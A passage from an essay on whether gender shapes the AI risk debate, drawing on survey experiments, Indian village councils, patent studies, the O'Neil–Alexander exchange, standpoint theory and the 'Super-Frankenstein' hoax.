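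Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change |
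|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes were increases. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, only the first was clearly significant. The one decrease, which the distraction argument predicts, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

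Reading a few alarming headlines therefore doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Repeated coverage over several years could have a different effect.

The experiments also measured concern without limiting the total, so someone could rate every risk eight out of ten. Money and time are limited. A foundation that spends $1 million on preventing a takeover can't spend the same $1 million on tracing deepfakes, and a parliamentary committee with ten hearings has to choose its topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise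 and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Legislators have sometimes dealt with the two kinds of risk separately. In September 2024 California's governor signed laws against sexual deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic harms. Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023) noted that no US federal law banned fake nudes. Congress passed one, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. Alarm about extinction did not prevent these laws, though they might have passed sooner if politicians had heard less about it.

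Britain offers better evidence for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with a limited budget had explicitly put some dangers ahead of discrimination. But the government may have been motivated more by national security and relations with Washington than by fear of an AI takeover, and one of the new priorities, child sexual abuse images, is a present harm.

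Whether private funding crowds out work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Effective altruists in the 2024 survey wanted to give about 37% of resources to near-term causes that help people and 24% to those that help animals. If their movement's donors stopped funding AI safety, much of the money would probably go to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare, and little to research on biased hiring software. A university department or newspaper that covers both kinds of AI risk has to choose between them more directly.

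### Village councils in India

The best evidence that leaders' gender can change priorities comes from rural India. A constitutional amendment required the states to reserve a third of village council headships for women. Officials ranked the councils by an old administrative number and picked every third one, so the selection was effectively random. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, surveyed public works in 265 village councils in two districts, one in West Bengal and one in Rajasthan. Women led only 6.5% of the unreserved councils in the West Bengal district and 1.7% in the Rajasthan district.

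Chattopadhyay and Duflo used formal requests to the council to find out what men and women wanted. In West Bengal women complained more than men about both drinking water and roads, and councils reserved for women invested more in both. In Rajasthan women complained more about water but less about roads, and the reserved councils there invested more in water and less in roads. The reversal on roads is hard to explain if female heads just spent more on everything or favored the same kinds of project everywhere.

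Besides being women, the new heads tended to have less experience, come from poorer backgrounds and have less hope of re-election. Chattopadhyay and Duflo tested whether these differences explained the effect of reserving headships and found no evidence that they did. J-PAL, a research centre that Duflo co-founded, adds that the female heads were no more responsive to women's requests than to men's, but that their own preferences were closer to those of other women.

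West Bengal had earlier tried a weaker policy, reserving a third of ordinary council seats for women from 1993. Women became 36% of councillors, but only 196 of the state's 3,324 councils chose a woman as head, the one position with real power. Many people considered the policy a disappointment, and in 1998 the state began to reserve headships as well. If the AI field works the same way, inviting more women to speak at conferences will change priorities less than putting women in charge of budgets.

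A change of leader does not always change policy. In 2014 Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko compared American cities where a woman had narrowly beaten a man for mayor with cities where a man had narrowly beaten a woman. They found no effect on crime rates, the size of city government or how it divided its spending. Chattopadhyay and Duflo describe a standard theory that would explain this, in which a leader's own preferences make no difference if politicians have to promise what voters want in order to win. The directors of a private foundation face no voters, so they should be freer to follow their own views. A company's chief executive faces no voters either, but has to satisfy investors and customers.

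### Inventors and women's health

Research on patents is more relevant to AI because it concerns what experts choose to work on. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used software to analyse American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health, and the difference held across decades and research areas. In The Conversation, Koning put the number of patents at 441,504 and wrote that men more often worked on subjects such as prostate problems and women on subjects such as menopause. In 2010 only 16.2% of patents came from teams with at least as many women as men.

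Koning and colleagues calculated that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women over the period, an increase of 12%. This implies that about 54,000 inventions in the data, roughly 12% of all the patents, focused on women. If the rate for all-male teams was also about 12%, the rate for all-female teams was about 16%, so most inventions by women did not focus on women.

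Nobody assigned these inventors to their teams at random. Women who wanted to work on women's health may have been especially likely to become inventors, in which case recruiting more women from the general population would have a smaller effect. But the difference appeared even within narrow disease areas, so women's choice of different branches of medicine cannot explain all of it.

The same percentages would produce a modest change in AI research. Suppose 10% of men in a research field studied sexual deepfakes, and women were 35% more likely to do so. If the share of women rose from 20% to 50%, the share of researchers studying sexual deepfakes would rise from 10.7% to about 11.8%. In a field of 5,000 people, that would add more than 50 researchers on the subject, which could be valuable, but most of the field's work would stay the same.

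We can't tell from the patents or the councils whether women would do less work on extinction. In both cases, women gave more attention to needs that women felt more often or more strongly than men did. Protection from sexual deepfakes is such a need, because most victims are women. A catastrophe that killed everyone would harm men as much as women, so these studies give no reason to expect women to neglect it. A field with more women might do more work on deepfakes and less on a topic such as chatbots' sense of humour, without doing less on extinction.

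### Women in charge of money and companies

Women already hold some of the positions with control over which AI risks get funding. Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, founded Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. Daniela Amodei is president of Anthropic, a company that talks about such risks more than most. These two examples don't show what women in general would do in such positions, because people who already cared about catastrophic risk may have chosen these women or chosen to work with them.

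OpenAI's board is a rare case in which the number of women in power changed suddenly, from two to none in November 2023. If women tended to prioritise present harms over catastrophic risk, the company should then have paid more attention to catastrophic risk. But in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had created to work out how to control superintelligent AI. The case is weak evidence either way, because the two men who led that team had just resigned and the company was under heavy pressure to release products.

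Gebru's departure from Google also illustrates how an employer can affect the research agenda. Although she held a senior position and had a paper ready to publish, her managers could still tell her to take her name off it. She then founded an independent research institute, where she hired labour organisers and refugee advocates as well as academics. If the institute studies different harms from those Google studies, it could be because of her gender, her colleagues' backgrounds or because no technology company can veto its papers.

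A funder could separate some of these causes by randomly assigning grant proposals to male and female reviewers with the same training. Half the proposals might concern catastrophic risk and half present harms. If women scored present-harm proposals higher, relative to catastrophic-risk proposals, than men did, gender would be affecting priorities among people in the same discipline who work for the same funder. The funder could also recruit half the reviewers from AI companies and half from universities to test whether their employers affected their scores.

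## Can the gender of those who warn count as evidence about the risk?

Even if men dominate the debate and steer its priorities, they could still be right about the danger. Some critics nevertheless treat the identity of those giving the warning as a reason to doubt it. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over this in October 2017.

### O'Neil's four groups

O'Neil's essay "Know Thy Futurist" appeared in Boston Review on 4 October. She wanted to understand the motives and backgrounds of people who theorise about the future, "however unscientifically", because they have money, political influence and access to powerful algorithms. She sorted them by whether they believe in a singularity, a moment when technology improves so fast that it transforms existence, and by whether the future worries them.

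| Group | Examples | How O'Neil described the members |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in a singularity, not worried | The inventor Ray Kurzweil; people trying to live forever | Very rich, mostly young or middle-aged white men who have never been oppressed |
| Believe in a singularity, worried | LessWrong; some effective altruists; Elon Musk, with reservations | Mostly men, but with more women than the first group |
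| Don't talk about a singularity, not worried | Paid speakers at TED-style conferences | More women still; less wealthy, but hoping to be rich and famous |
| Don't believe in a singularity, worried | O'Neil herself | Mostly women, gay men and people of colour, with little money or influence |

She put the first group in the top 0.1% by wealth but gave no figures for the gender or race of any group. She also did not treat a larger share of women as a sign that a group was right. The third group had more women than the first two, but she wrote that this "does not denote progress", because she saw its members as a sales force for the rich.

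Her main complaint about the first group was what she called the "I win" blind spot, the belief that a system must be good if it works for me. She had evidence for her own group's worries, such as personality tests that reject qualified job applicants and risk scores that lead judges to pass longer sentences. She said much less about extinction. In Boston Review, she called existential risks "unlikely" and quoted an extravagant calculation from Nick Bostrom's institute as self-parody, but she did not explain why a catastrophe was unlikely.

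### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied five days later with *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, a post on Slate Star Codex, his blog at the time. He first objected that O'Neil claimed to tell readers what to think about the future but made no arguments about the future itself. He paraphrased her as saying that the first three groups are wrong because they contain too many privileged white men, so the fourth must be right.

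He also thought O'Neil misunderstood the singularity, since her examples included medical treatments that have little to do with it. He complained that the only technologies she thought worth worrying about were forms of algorithmic bias, while she listed "better quality of life through medical breakthroughs" among the interests of rich men. He denied that the groups were enemies. People mainly interested in superintelligence had organised a conference at Asilomar, California, that gave a lot of time to algorithmic bias and ended with principles urging work on both. Finally, he was appalled by her remark that an imagined singularity would make no difference to an average person whom automated systems already treat as a loser, and he replied that the person would be dead if the singularity went badly.

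Alexander's paraphrase is unfair to O'Neil. She never wrote that the fourth group was right because of who belonged to it, and her dismissal of the third group, despite the women in it, suggests she was judging people by whose interests they served. He also quoted her comment that Musk "probably belongs" with the wealthy optimists but left out that she had put him with the worriers.

But his first objection is right about extinction. Readers of O'Neil's essay learn about futurists but get no new reason to expect a catastrophe or to rule one out. That would be fine if the essay were only about futurists, but O'Neil also asked why most of them were talking about "sci-fi fantasies". Whether a danger is a fantasy depends on what machines will be able to do, and describing the people who fear it can't settle that.

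Three readers mentioned Alexander's reply in comments on *Essays* (2017), a post on O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, but she did not answer there. She has kept the part of her argument that concerns power. In a July 2026 SuperDataScience interview, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she recalled that people at a 2017 TED conference felt technology was happening *for* them, while the workers she had interviewed for her book felt it was happening *to* them. Those workers included truckers, who are overwhelmingly men. If truckers are among the people technology harms, being a man is a poor measure of the privilege she was describing.

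### Judging speakers before arguments

In *Defense against discourse*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman gave a reason why someone might sensibly ignore futurists' arguments and ask what the futurists want. He suggested that most people have learned that a person making an abstract argument is usually recruiting allies. Two AI researchers had imagined software so persuasive that a web browser would need to screen text from strangers before displaying it, and Hoffman wrote that most people may already live in that world. On his account, someone who can't screen arguments is safer checking whether the speaker is a friend.

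Hoffman used OpenAI as an example. He thought nearly every credible argument about AI risk implied that the company's original mission was the wrong one, so anyone who had used those arguments to predict what people would do would have been badly mistaken. This is a good reason to distrust a speaker's plans, but it does not make the speaker's argument wrong. Hoffman told a commenter that the core arguments for worrying about AI safety were correct. He also found O'Neil's kind of distrust sad, because a person can use it to avoid almost any discussion.

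One of his commenters defended it more simply, arguing that people who can't evaluate an argument can only evaluate the person making it, as most patients do with doctors. Another commenter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replied that O'Neil's essay was unfair even as a study of motives. He pointed out that she gave effective altruism only three paragraphs and used part of them to discuss the suffering of plankton.

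Even when a listener has to decide whom to trust, gender is a poor guide, because many of the best-known people who dismiss the danger are also men. Someone who discounts Geoffrey Hinton for being a man has to discount Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun as well, and is no closer to knowing whom to trust. It would be more useful to ask who has made accurate predictions about AI before, or who loses money by speaking.

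### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call rejecting or accepting a belief only because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. A dream is an unreliable source of chemistry, but other chemists could test the structure, and it explained how benzene behaves. Similarly, even if Bostrom first worried about AI because he wanted to be a superhero, anyone can check whether a machine with a harmless goal would have reason to resist being switched off. Pinker's remark about alpha males is also about where the worry comes from, so it can't by itself show that the worry is wrong.

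The origin of a claim matters more when people accept it on trust. Suppose a listener who can't follow the technical arguments thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She then hears a warning from a researcher who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

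She then learns that this researcher loves drama and would have given the warning 80% of the time either way. His warning is therefore not evidence of danger or of safety, so she should go back to 10% but no lower. An explanation of someone's motives can at most cancel the support that their word gave to a belief. It can't show that the belief is false or weaken any argument that she can check for herself.

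To apply this to gender, she would need to know that men are more likely than women to raise false alarms about technology. Research on risk suggests, if anything, the opposite, since men on average rate many hazards as less dangerous than women do. Taking a man's warning slightly more seriously because men tend to play dangers down would also rest on a weak argument, since an average for the public reveals little about one computer scientist.

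The shared background of the people who warn is a better reason than their gender to be cautious about their agreement. Agreement among 100 researchers that AI is dangerous would be much stronger evidence if each had worked it out independently than if 99 of them had been persuaded by the same book. Many of the people who worried early on read the same authors and the same online forum. But a group of women who had all read the same book would raise the same problem.

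### What a mostly male group of believers shows

If a field has 800 men and 200 women, and a quarter of each group believe in AI doom, there are 200 male believers and 50 female ones. Men and women in this example are equally likely to believe, but 80% of the believers are men because 80% of the field is male.

Now suppose that 30% of the 800 men and 10% of the 200 women think catastrophe is likely. That is 240 men and 20 women, so 92% of the believers are men. Men and women in the same field are reaching different conclusions, perhaps because the men tend to exaggerate the danger or the women tend to underestimate it. If catastrophe is likely, 70% of the men and 90% of the women are wrong, and if it isn't, 30% of the men and 10% of the women are. The survey figures would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which group has judged better.

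The difference might not come from gender at all. Suppose 600 of the men and 50 of the women work in a specialty where 40% of both men and women believe in doom, and nobody outside it does. That would also produce 240 male and 20 female believers.

A gap between men's and women's beliefs about the risk is a reason to investigate further. Researchers could ask both groups which premises they reject and compare their past forecasts about AI with what happened. That comparison would be direct evidence about whose judgement to trust.

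### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory offers a more careful argument that a person's social position matters to knowledge. It grew out of Marx's idea that workers can see things about an economy that owners have no reason to notice. In the 1980s feminist philosophers extended this idea to women. Sandra Harding argued that research becomes more objective when it starts with questions from the lives of people with less power, and when researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their data. She called this "strong objectivity".

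Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued in her 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges" that everyone sees the world from a particular position. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She also warned against romanticising the views of the powerless, which she thought needed critical examination too.

In its strongest form, the theory is about which questions people ask and which data they notice. It does not hold that women are automatically right. As a student, for example, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software failed to register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. A lighter-skinned colleague could have used the same software for years without seeing a problem. Buolamwini's experience prompted the question behind her later work on facial analysis, but anyone, whatever their skin colour, can check the error rates she and Timnit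 Gebru found.

O'Neil describes a similar "I win" blind spot, in which people whom hiring software has never rejected have less reason to ask whether it is fair. This is a good reason to include people whom such systems have disadvantaged when deciding what to investigate, and it supports her group's claims to be heard on present harms.

It is harder to say whose position helps in judging extinction risk, because nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Engineers who watch models misbehave in tests may notice things that outsiders miss, and most of those engineers are men. People whose ancestors were conquered by invaders with better weapons may find it easier to imagine losing control to something more capable. In both cases standpoint theory would give the warnings more weight, while critics of male doomers usually want to use it to discount them.

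A standard objection is that the theory needs a neutral standard, which it seems to rule out. If every view is partial, it is unclear what makes one better than another. If researchers have an impartial way to tell, they could apply it to the claims directly and ignore who made them. The philosopher Louise Antony called this problem the "bias paradox" in 1993. Women also disagree with one another and live very different lives, so there may be no single women's standpoint.

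Defenders such as the philosopher Alison Wylie reply that nobody has to rank positions in advance, because whether a position helps depends on the subject and can be judged by the results. This answer fits Buolamwini's case well, since her position led to a finding that others could confirm. It also means that a critic who thinks women see AI risk more clearly must point to what women have seen.

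### The "Super-Frankenstein" hoax

In 2017 and 2018 Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 deliberately absurd or unethical papers and sent them to journals in fields they called "grievance studies", such as gender studies. As they reported in Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), journals had accepted seven by the time they revealed the hoax. They had given up on six, and the other seven were still unresolved, including "Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary", which they had submitted to *Feminist Theory* under the invented name Stephanie Moore.

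The paper's argument, without the jargon, is that AI learns from human culture and so absorbs its prejudices. Safety researchers want to control superintelligent machines as powerful men have controlled women and minorities, and the paper argues that a machine people dominate will learn to dominate. It says white men are afraid because they glimpse what it would be like to be dominated themselves. Like Frankenstein, they risk making a monster by denying their creation empathy, so the paper concludes that AI research needs feminist theories of knowledge.

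On 17 July 2018 *Feminist Theory* replied that two experts had found the paper "a strong piece" and invited "Moore" to revise and resubmit it. The only reviewer comments that Boghossian and colleagues published asked for a shorter paper in the journal's format. The hoax ended before the journal made a final decision, so the journal never accepted or published the paper.

The reviewers should have asked for more. The invented author asserts that white men are creating AI because they are losing confidence in their ability to control women, but she offers no evidence of what any AI researcher thinks. She also lists Pinker among the people worried about AI risk, although she quotes the essay in which he dismisses it. The episode shows that two reviewers at one journal were willing to accept an untested claim about men's motives.

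The hoax can't show how common this is. The hoaxers did not send comparable papers to journals in other fields, where reviewers might have been just as lenient. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz concluded in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* that the experiment was flawed and "failed to provide the evidence it sought". The gender scholars Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) replied to the hoaxers that peer review depends on honesty and that publication does not turn a paper into dogma.

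The hoaxers also made the paper sound stranger than it was. In their summary, "Moore" recommends giving AI control over humanity, but in the text she objects to the whole idea of a superintelligent "instrument of 'control'". Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, found similar exaggerations in the hoaxers' accounts of other papers. For instance, they said one paper proposed training men like dogs, though its text called the training "purely metaphorical".

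Rejecting every claim in the paper because hoaxers wrote it would be another case of the genetic fallacy. They cited real research, including a 2017 study in *Science* by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, which found that software trained on ordinary text picks up human stereotypes. They also cited Alison Adam, who argued in the 1990s that AI projects of the time treated the common sense of a small group of professional men as everyone's. Readers can test Adam's claim by looking at what the programmers wrote into their systems, but they can't use her argument or the hoax to judge how likely a takeover is.
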